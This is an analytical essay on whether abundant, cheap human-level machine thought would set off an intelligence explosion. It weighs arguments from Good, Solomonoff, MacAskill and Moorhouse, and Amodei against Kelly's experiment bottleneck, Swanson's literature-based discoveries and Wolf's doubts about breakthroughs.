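# Would cheap machine thought cause an intelligence explosion?

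## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI improving AI, and that compresses years of progress into months or less. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. For decades it circulated mostly among futurists, science-fiction writers and a handful of academics. It has since reached the centre of the field: in September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), twenty-two authors who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urged heads of government to prepare for one in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

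Language models now produce text, code and reasoning at or near human level, in quantities that no human workforce could match. This has made a broader version of the question pressing: would knowledge grow explosively if machines could supply vast amounts of human-level thought at little cost? Human-level thought here means reasoning of the quality a competent human expert produces on the same task. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave "explosive" a usable meaning: "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

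### Discovery in general, and AI research in particular

People who answer yes often don't specify which of two claims they mean. One is that cheap machine thought would speed up discovery in every field. The other is that better AI systems would do better AI research, which would produce still better systems.

Either claim could be true without the other. If AI halves the time it takes to find a new battery material, the battery doesn't make the next AI system any better. An AI company's systems might also find a way to run twice as many copies of themselves on the same chips, and use those copies to look for further efficiency gains, while biology laboratories continue at their old pace for years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under their own headings, separate from progress in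 AI capabilities.

Authors also disagree about how strong the feedback in AI research must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, decline to set a threshold and call any exact speed fairly arbitrary. On their usage, it could count as an explosion if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster, even if progress then stayed at the new speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter standard for an explosion driven by software. It requires a self-sustaining loop, in which AI progress accelerates even with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. Two forecasters could therefore both expect progress to become ten times faster and then stay at that speed, but disagree about whether this would be an intelligence explosion.

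### Where the idea came from

Good's 1962 essay already contains most of the claim. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that stage, he thought, science would develop explosively and medicine would make major advances every month. He guessed this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted an explosion in machine intelligence rather than in science, reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity and that a sufficiently clever machine would therefore do it better than us.

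In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) started from a machine with only roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields and asked what would happen if people copied it. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind advances in computer science, and that ten thousand copies of the machine, built within about ten years, would come close to matching them. In his model, machine researchers then make computing cheaper, which makes more machine researchers affordable. To convey the result, he asked readers to imagine a century's advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

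The word "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use of it to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

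The word "singularity" already had several meanings when the philosopher David Chalmers sorted them in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). In a loose sense, it is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself used it for Good's recursion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not any quantity goes to infinity. Popular use is closest to the loose sense. It means a point past which change is too fast to foresee, and the word is best kept for that meaning. A clearer term for the strict sense is "singular growth", which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses for the growth of any quantity that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model of it held.

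Chalmers's explosion also differs from the one that worries Chan and colleagues. His must reach superintelligence, which he defined as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but he allowed decades for each step. The 2026 definition does not require superintelligence and shortens the timescale to months.

### A superhuman machine, or a great many ordinary experts

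Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Cheap human-level thought is a much weaker supposition, since each piece of it is only as good as a competent expert's work. Good's argument does not automatically apply to it, because that argument relies on the machine being better than its designers at designing machines. An expert-level machine only equals them and has to make up the difference in numbers and speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do start from human-level AI, but their definition makes it the beginning of a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, and whether that chain holds still has to be argued.

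Good considered the weaker case, in which machines have only a modicum of intelligence but an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He expected even these machines to transform scientific research. If machine intelligence could go no further, which he thought unlikely, the main hope of an explosive development would, in his view, lie with specially bred human geniuses. Vinge also doubted that more thinking could make up for a lack of better thinking. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. Without true superhumanity, he expected a glut of new technology that nobody would properly absorb.

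The dog example supports the claim that running a mind faster doesn't make it a different kind of mind, but it doesn't show that more human-level thought would add nothing to science. A dog does no science at any speed, whereas human-level thought has produced all the science there is, so more of it should produce at least some more.

Solomonoff guessed the opposite in an afterthought to his paper. He suggested that multiplying a machine's capacity by some number would raise its scientific productivity by much more than that number, because its parts could share everything in full detail, while human scientists have to talk. He had no data for this. Ord explains that economists who model research usually assume that twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.

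### Generation, verification and use

"Thought" here covers only the part of research called generation, which means producing candidate ideas, hypotheses, proofs or designs before anyone knows whether they are right. For example, a chemist might ask a language model for molecules that could block an overactive enzyme involved in a disease, and by evening have ten thousand structures, each with a competent paragraph on why it could work.

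Verification means finding out whether a candidate is right or works, by proof, experiment, measurement or use. For the drug, it begins with making the molecule, which will be impractical for some of the ten thousand candidates. Researchers then test whether it blocks the enzyme in a dish, whether it reaches the right tissue in an animal, whether it damages the liver, and eventually whether patients who take it do better than patients who don't. Candidates that pass one stage may fail the next. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however quickly anyone can think.

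Putting a drug into use adds its own delays. A factory has to make it at scale, a regulator has to approve it and doctors have to prescribe it. Side effects too rare to appear in a trial may then turn up in ordinary patients, which means deciding again whether the drug works well enough to keep using.

A discovery is a candidate that is new, has passed verification and matters to the field. On that first evening the model had discovered nothing, although one of its structures might become a discovery several years later. Cheap thought could still help with the later steps. It might identify toxic molecules before anyone makes them, or find a trial design that needs fewer patients. So to answer the question, we still need to know how much of the total time and cost is in steps that more thinking can shorten.

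How much research depends on physical experiments varies a lot by field. A computer can check a formal proof without any. Davidson and colleagues describe work on AI software as entirely virtual, whereas research on new chips needs physical experiments. Even for software, they estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. AI software's freedom from physical experiments is the main reason the claim about AI research might hold up where the claim about science in general does not.

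### Three ways for a quantity to grow

"Explosive" can also refer to the shape of a curve. Modellers commonly write

dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p determines how much the level already reached affects the next gain. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other work on AI research uses for something else.)

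When p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the gain, and growth is slower than exponential. When p equals 1, doubling A doubles the gain, and growth is exponential, with A rising by the same percentage every year. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, so the percentage rate keeps rising, which is called super-exponential growth. Under this formula the growth is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Other formulas can produce super-exponential growth that is not singular.

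Let A start at 1 and set k at 0.1 a year, so that every curve begins by growing at 10% a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no value: infinite at year 10 |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second takes 2.5 years, and the third takes 1.25 years. With p = 1, every doubling takes about 7 years. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes a little over 8 years and the second takes nearly 12.

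The difference is easy to see in the table because p is 2. With p = 1.1 and the same k, the curve still reaches infinity, but only after a hundred years, and after twenty years A is 9.3, against 7.4 for the exponential. An exponential with a slightly higher k would close most of that gap. So an exponent above 1 need not have dramatic effects soon, and a couple of decades of noisy data may not show whether the exponent is above or below 1.

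No serious author expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Solomonoff's equations do so after about eleven years on one set of assumptions, but he wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only a growth factor of at least 100 by then. Chalmers points to physical limits. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes in the infinity, and he reports that even Ray Kurzweil, a leading populariser of the singularity, found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Exponential growth eventually flattens too, but it is still a useful description of the early part of a process. The disagreement is over how long a curve with p above 1 might fit, and how far A would climb in that time.

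The meaning of A also matters. For the claim about discovery in general, A should be verified knowledge. In recent models of AI research, A is often computational efficiency, the amount of research labour that a given stock of computing power can supply. Ord remarks that this really describes a "labour explosion". Such models are reasonable for an exploding supply of human-level thought, but by themselves they do not determine what happens to the stock of verified knowledge.

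### Three answers

Those who predict an explosion expect cheap expert-level labour, above all in AI research, to push p above 1 for long enough to matter. Some expect this very soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Others reply that discovery requires testing, so even if machines produce a thousand times as many candidate ideas, verified knowledge will still grow only as fast as experiments allow. In a note to Good's 1962 essay, an associate editor of the volume similarly warned that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. That worry is still reasonable, though the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

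The remaining answer is that progress speeds up without an explosion. Its defenders accept that cheap thought helps, perhaps enormously, but they expect the steps that machines can't take over to limit the overall speed. In the equation, k rises, possibly by a lot, and p stays at or below 1.

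## The case that cheap thought would set off an explosion

Good's argument of 1965 is short enough to set out as numbered steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. People will build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine will be better at designing machines than any human.
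5. So it will be able to design a machine better than itself.
6. Its successor will be able to do the same, and so on, until machine intelligence has left human intelligence far behind.

Step 5 is plausible because humans designed the first machine, and a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step 6 needs the premise, which Good left out, that a better designer makes a proportionately better successor. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, the next improvement is 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. If each improvement is 10% instead, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine.

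Chalmers noticed the gap and defended the missing premise with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* condenses a good reply from the philosopher David Thorstad, that some of Turing's peers may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. The example therefore shows how much design ability matters, but leaves open whether more intelligence brings proportionately more of it.

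Even real feedback can have very little effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers, including Xerox's own engineers, trips to the library. Photocopiers therefore helped to improve photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once.

### Doubling speed in ever shorter rounds

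Solomonoff's version of the argument requires only that machines become faster or cheaper to run, not that they become cleverer than their designers. Chalmers credits him with the idea, though the figures people usually quote come from a short 1996 restatement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. Machines of human ability then take over, and each doubling still requires two years of thinking at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months.

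| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2× |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8× |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16× |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024× |

The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 4 and never passes it. On paper, speed becomes infinite four years after the machines take over. This is singular growth, with p = 2 in the formula dA/dt = k·A^p. (If speed rises smoothly rather than in jumps, the limit comes after 2.9 years.)

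The model replaces Good's unstated premise with one we can at least try to measure, that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling needed twice as much thinking as the last, each would take two years and growth would only be exponential. The model also assumes that progress requires only thinking. That's a bad assumption for hardware, because improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, as Chan and colleagues point out. It's a better one for software, because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately.

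### How fast the supply is growing

Good and Solomonoff could say little about how many machine researchers there would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate this using "AI research effort", the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems working on research. Once AI matches human researchers, they expect this number to grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue.

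They get the figure by multiplying two trends. First, they estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) By early 2025, a faster model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. Second, they estimate that the computing power available for running models grows roughly 2.5-fold a year. They base this mostly on the output of the chip company Nvidia and check it against AI companies' revenues. Ten times the efficiency on 2.5 times the computing power gives 25 times as many copies.

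This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which the factor of 2.5 already covers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that chips improve by about 1.35-fold a year for the same money, and taking that out leaves growth of about 18-fold a year. They also offer some theoretical support for the tenfold figure, claiming that doubling the effective computing power used in training roughly halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they derive a different relationship, in which that computing power must quadruple to halve the running cost. On that basis the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year. So the estimate relies on the price data and gets little support from the theory.

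But the 25-fold figure counts only additional copies of an equally good model. Developers can also use their gains to build better models, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would often be worth more than extra copies. According to an informal estimate from Anthropic, improvements made after the main training run would add another factor of three a year, bringing the total to 75-fold.

By comparison, the number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster, which is 2,400% a year (a 25-fold increase) divided by 4%. At that rate, AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months, and at eightfold a year it doubles every four months. The human research workforce, growing at 4% a year, takes about 18 years to double.

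Fast growth in AI's contribution to research matters little while that contribution is small, so the argument only starts to work once AI contributes about as much as humans do. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible in well under one.

### How large the supply could already be

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

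Their supplement shows the calculation. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for about a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

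We can turn this into a year's supply of research, bearing in mind that machines don't take weekends or holidays:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens a day × 365 days | 3,650 trillion tokens a year |
| 500,000 tokens a day × 230 working days | 115 million tokens per researcher-year |
| 3,650 trillion ÷ 115 million | about 32 million researcher-years |

With the same tenfold uncertainty, the range is 3 million to 320 million researcher-years. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's working researchers at roughly ten million, so the central figure is about three years of the whole world's research labour, from one company, every year. It relies on several assumptions:

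- The company uses all of its capacity for running models on research and serves no customers. If it used 1%, it would get about 320,000 researcher-years, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.
- The models really do expert work. Chan and colleagues make this a condition of the estimate, and counting tokens can't establish it, because a failed run also uses tokens.
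- An expert-level model costs no more to run than current models. If it needed ten times as much computing power per token, the supply would be a tenth as large.
- A day's work takes about as many tokens in other fields as it does in AI research.
- The copies' work adds up, with no duplication and no time lost to coordination.
- Somebody else provides the laboratories, data and computing power that the researchers need for experiments.

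I trust the last two least. Nobody has tried to find useful work for 32 million researchers in one field, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that most of them would be waiting for results.

Chan and colleagues expect that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

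### What copies have that people lack

Besides differing in size, a research workforce made of software would be quicker to expand and upgrade than a human one. It takes well over twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and the next scientist has to start from the beginning. A developer trains a model once and can then start as many copies as its chips can run, each with everything the model learned in training. After training a better model, the developer can replace the whole workforce in a day.

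Each copy can also think faster than a person, which helps with problems whose steps depend on each other, where adding more people wouldn't. And one model can be an expert in many fields, so it can use statistics to answer a question in chemistry without a chemist having to meet a statistician. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that spends the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. They add that human brains didn't evolve for science, whereas developers can train AI systems specifically to do research.

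Running a million copies of one model has some limits. What one copy learns while working doesn't automatically reach the others, which have to read its notes or wait for a new round of training. The copies also share blind spots, so if one overlooks an idea, the others may well overlook it too.

Greater numbers may also not make up for a lack of talent. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that making AI systems smarter could be worth more than running more of them. That seems right, but it weakens the case for an explosion from human-level thought alone. If a crowd can't outplay Kasparov, 20 million competent researchers might not produce what one exceptional researcher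 would. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility. Chess may overstate the problem, since a crowd has to agree on a single move, while researchers can pursue thousands of ideas at once and need only one of them to work.

### From more effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To get there from research effort, they use an idea production function, which is a formula relating the rate of new knowledge to the number of researchers and the knowledge already held:

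growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, and the −2.4 means that progress gets harder as technology advances. Research effort has grown 4% a year, which in this formula makes technology grow 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity multiplies by about 3.5 in a century.

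Research effort has to rise about 21-fold to make progress ten times faster straight away. Because discoveries get harder, effort also has to grow 40% a year to keep progress that fast for a decade, which multiplies it by another 29. Altogether, effort must rise about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year, which is far below 25-fold a year.

Research also needs equipment and experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The calculation assumes that research is 70% thought and 30% physical inputs, and that more of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, for example, no amount of planning will produce the result on the first day.

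They give three replies. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine didn't advance at all. Second, with so much machine thought available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the data. Third, AI systems have the advantages over people described above.

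The first of these seems weaker to me than the second. A decade with brilliant mathematics and no new medicines might average out to a century of progress, but most people wouldn't recognise it as one. Better experiments would help in nearly every field.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that much depends on the formula. In a footnote, they try a version in which multiplying effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Even a ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only a little more than ten times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case no longer seems clear on this version.

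### If the trend can't last

The obvious objection to the figure of 25-fold growth a year is that such growth can't last. Over ten years it would multiply AI research effort by about 95 trillion. Power supplies, chip factories and investors' money would surely run out well before then, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to hit power and other limits within about a decade. They also accept that the gains from scaling up models might shrink even sooner.

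Their reply is that the conclusion needs much less. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used for training stops growing and no software feedback loop appears. Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power for running models doubles every year. Research effort still grows fivefold a year and ends the decade ten million times larger, against a requirement of 10,000. (Elsewhere they give the low end as ten billion, which doesn't match their own table.)

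I think this answers most of the objection, but the conclusion isn't quite as safe as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. They write in their summary that rapid progress would follow even if computing power stopped growing completely in the near term. But their conservative scenario includes a thousandfold increase in computing power for running models. Without that increase, efficiency alone would multiply research effort by about 10,000, which only just meets the requirement. Efficiency might also improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing, because some software improvements bring large gains only in models trained with a lot of computing power, as Chan and colleagues note.

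MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that total research effort would grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is true, since a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which is six times the human rate. But over a decade, 24% annual growth multiplies effort by less than nine, far short of 600. A wide range of slowdowns would therefore leave AI research effort growing much faster than the human workforce, but still too slowly to deliver a century of progress in a decade.

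### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology by different reasoning. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system well beyond human level that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

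Amodei doesn't think that intelligence alone would be enough. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks what limits the returns to intelligence. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells and animals, for example, take time to grow. Some fields lack data, and more thought can't supply the missing measurements. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody could predict them far ahead. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. No intelligence can break physical laws. He expects these limits to hold progress back a great deal in the short run, but he expects intelligence to overcome many of them in the longer run, for example by designing experiments that work in a dish instead of in an animal.

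He expects a tenfold speedup because much of the progress in biology has come from a small number of discoveries, mostly new ways to measure or change living things, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that talented people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier, and that more talent would produce them much faster. If he's right, cheap thought would speed up the experiments themselves, which is a better argument than saying that theory can advance quickly without them. But the argument relies on a few striking cases, and he presents the tenfold figure as an informed guess. It also assumes genius, so it gives less reason to expect the same speedup from a large supply of competent work.

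He has since put more weight on AI research itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that it might be only one or two years from building its own successor autonomously.

### A box that is usually wrong

All of these estimates count thought as if it were reliable, but machine-made ideas often aren't. The essayist Scott Alexander (2019) gave the best-known argument that this may not matter much. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, he imagined a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander thought the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world. He guessed this would hold even if only 10% or 1% of its hypotheses were true, and even 0.1% seemed pretty good to him.

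At those rates, finding one true hypothesis would take an average of 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 tests. The error rate at which machine-made ideas stop being useful depends on what a test costs and what a success is worth. Suppose the box proposes cancer cures, a real one is worth $100 billion and each candidate costs $20 million to test. The box then pays for itself as long as more than one candidate in 5,000 works. If a computer could do the test for $1,000, one in 100 million would be enough, so where tests are cheap, a system can be wrong almost all the time and still be worth having.

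The tests also have to be good. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 hypotheses is true and that a test wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the true one passes and so do about 50 false ones, so most apparent successes are mistakes and someone has to test them again. Alexander argued that if somebody has had 99 stupid ideas and one that looks good, the stupid ones should make you more suspicious that the good one has a hidden flaw. He still thought such a person was more worth reading than somebody who is never badly wrong and never says anything new. A reader who had often used his argument later regretted it, partly because communities such as physics build on established results without rechecking them. Somebody has to filter out the bad ideas first, and that work grows with the number of ideas.

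Alexander placed the bottleneck in coming up with ideas. He argued that if Arthur Eddington hadn't tested relativity during the eclipse of 1919, somebody else would have, so "the bottleneck is in Einsteins". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, places it in the experiments instead. The box example can't settle this, because Alexander stipulates that the box's successes are as important as relativity and that people can test whatever it produces. Neither is guaranteed for a language model. A model that is right nine times out of ten could be worth much less than a box that is wrong 99.9% of the time, if the model is right about things that hardly matter.

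## The case that generating ideas is not discovering things

Kelly's argument in *Thinkism* (2008) that experiments are the bottleneck relies on problems where testing is slow or hasn't begun. He was answering a scenario popular among believers in the singularity. In it, an AI smarter than any human absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later, orders some from online laboratories and has working nanotechnology two days after that. Kelly answered that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

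### The facts aren't in the library

Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone "thinkism". As his main counterexample, he argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age by reading every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary facts. He also doubted that an AI could come up with working fusion in a day by contemplating the records of past nuclear experiments. He thought that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

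Kelly claims that much of the data we need doesn't exist yet, and that collecting it takes calendar time because cells and animals live at their own pace. The missing data is the more serious problem for a machine that only thinks. Suppose two explanations of ageing fit every published result equally well. A cleverer reader could invent more explanations, but nobody could tell which was right until someone made a measurement that could distinguish between them.

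A reader of the essay replied that biologists and astrophysicists already run experiments on detailed simulations, and that such experiments are a form of thinking. Simulations do replace some laboratory work, but Kelly had already noted that somebody must check a simulated cell against real cells, and that this check can't be hurried.

The essay is a stronger argument against an overnight singularity than against MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and hoped it would do so significantly. But he didn't estimate by how much, which is the point in dispute with MacAskill and Moorhouse.

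### A discovery that nobody had noticed

Sometimes the facts needed for a discovery are already in the library. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by reading. In people with Raynaud's, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts how Swanson compared the titles of two sets of papers by hand. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped too easily. Papers on fish oil reported that EPA, one of its fatty acids, reduced both problems. The two groups of researchers worked in separate fields, and nobody had put their results together. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

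He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general pattern, in which one body of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and no paper links A to C. Here A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's.

The clinical test came three years later. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed them to progressively colder water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

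Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. In five of the 11 primary patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The groups were small. If fish oil did nothing, counting the ways those six patients could have been split between the groups gives a 12% chance of a result at least this favourable, although the researchers' own analysis gave a p-value of 0.05.

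So Swanson's inference was at least partly right, and he didn't need a laboratory to make it. But it took a trial to show that the treatment seemed to work for one form of the disease and not the other, which he hadn't learned from his reading.

### How much more is there to find?

Swanson found a second case in 1988, when he identified eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, described what happened to the few earlier papers that had linked the two directly. In 1973 a German doctor had reported that magnesium injections quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Although this possible treatment had been published, other papers cited the article only twice in the next fifteen years. After Swanson drew attention to it and two similar papers, the three collected about 57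 citations in a decade, and nearly all the citing articles cited Swanson too.

Later research has supported magnesium fairly well as a migraine treatment. In *Magnesium and Migraine*, Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025) conclude that supplements are effective, but individual trials of magnesium infusions have had conflicting results. In one trial summarised in *The Role of Magnesium in Depression, Migraine, Alzheimer’s Disease, and Cognitive Health*, magnesium relieved pain in patients whose migraines come with an aura but not in the others.

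It's hard to say how many more such cases exist. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in research, reports that most published hypotheses in chemistry and social science fit Swanson's pattern of linking existing knowledge. If so, machines that can read everything should find many new hypotheses. But describing a hypothesis this way after it has succeeded is much easier than choosing the right link beforehand.

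Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances in the index of a medical database, which makes over 300 million disease-substance pairs. Testing each pair in a trial the size of the fish-oil trial would require 9.7 billion patients, more than the world's population. His software could list possible connections, but he wrote that recognising the plausible ones generally required human expertise.

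Automated versions have a thin track record. Researchers have often tested their programs by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's links. The program in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, for example, ranked magnesium first for migraine using only records from before 1988. That's encouraging, but its designers knew which answer they were looking for. *EpiphaNet*, which describes another such tool, cites evidence that Swanson's ideas had little influence on biomedical researchers.

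None of those programs could read a paper as an expert does, though, and cheap human-level thought would supply the judgement they lacked. It would probably lead to many more discoveries like Swanson's, but the existing literature is much less likely to yield an explanation of ageing.

### Choosing better experiments

Kelly's argument is also consistent with thought reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease and that each experiment takes two weeks. Switching off one gene at a time could take 38 years. If researchers could switch off half the genes at once and see whether the disease disappeared, each result would halve the list, and they would find the gene after ten experiments, or 20 weeks. If they could also run all ten experiments at the same time, with each gene switched off in a different combination of experiments, they would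 find it in two weeks.

Real biology is rarely this simple, since a cell with 500 of its genes switched off would probably die. The right answer also has to be on the list. Still, the example shows why the reply is a good one, because thought can save decades when researchers would otherwise search blindly. It can't reduce the time below two weeks unless it also leads to a faster way to measure, which is the kind of advance Amodei is counting on.

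### Good students and Einsteins

Swanson combined facts that other people had already published. Some critics think language models can't do much more than this, however many copies we run.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the argument in 2025 in *The Einstein AI model*, a response to Amodei's compressed century. He begins with his own career. He was a straight-A student who could predict what his examiners would ask, but when he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. If an idea wasn't in a book, he could invent only minor variations on known theories, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

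Wolf thinks people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up version of a good student. Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when accepted astronomy put the Earth at the centre. Wolf says that language models mostly fill gaps between things humans already know, and that developers judge them on exam questions with known answers. In Wolf's view, continuing this way would produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

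This directly challenges the supposition of cheap human-level thought, because a competent expert may be what Wolf means by a good student. Wolf agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs account for most of a century's progress. If good students almost never make such breakthroughs, adding millions more good students might not help much.

One of Wolf's examples counts against his argument. Biologists had known for decades about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Finding a new use for a known mechanism is fairly close to what Swanson did. Later evidence has also weakened Wolf's claim that language models hadn't yet created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have since confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist,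 an AI research system.

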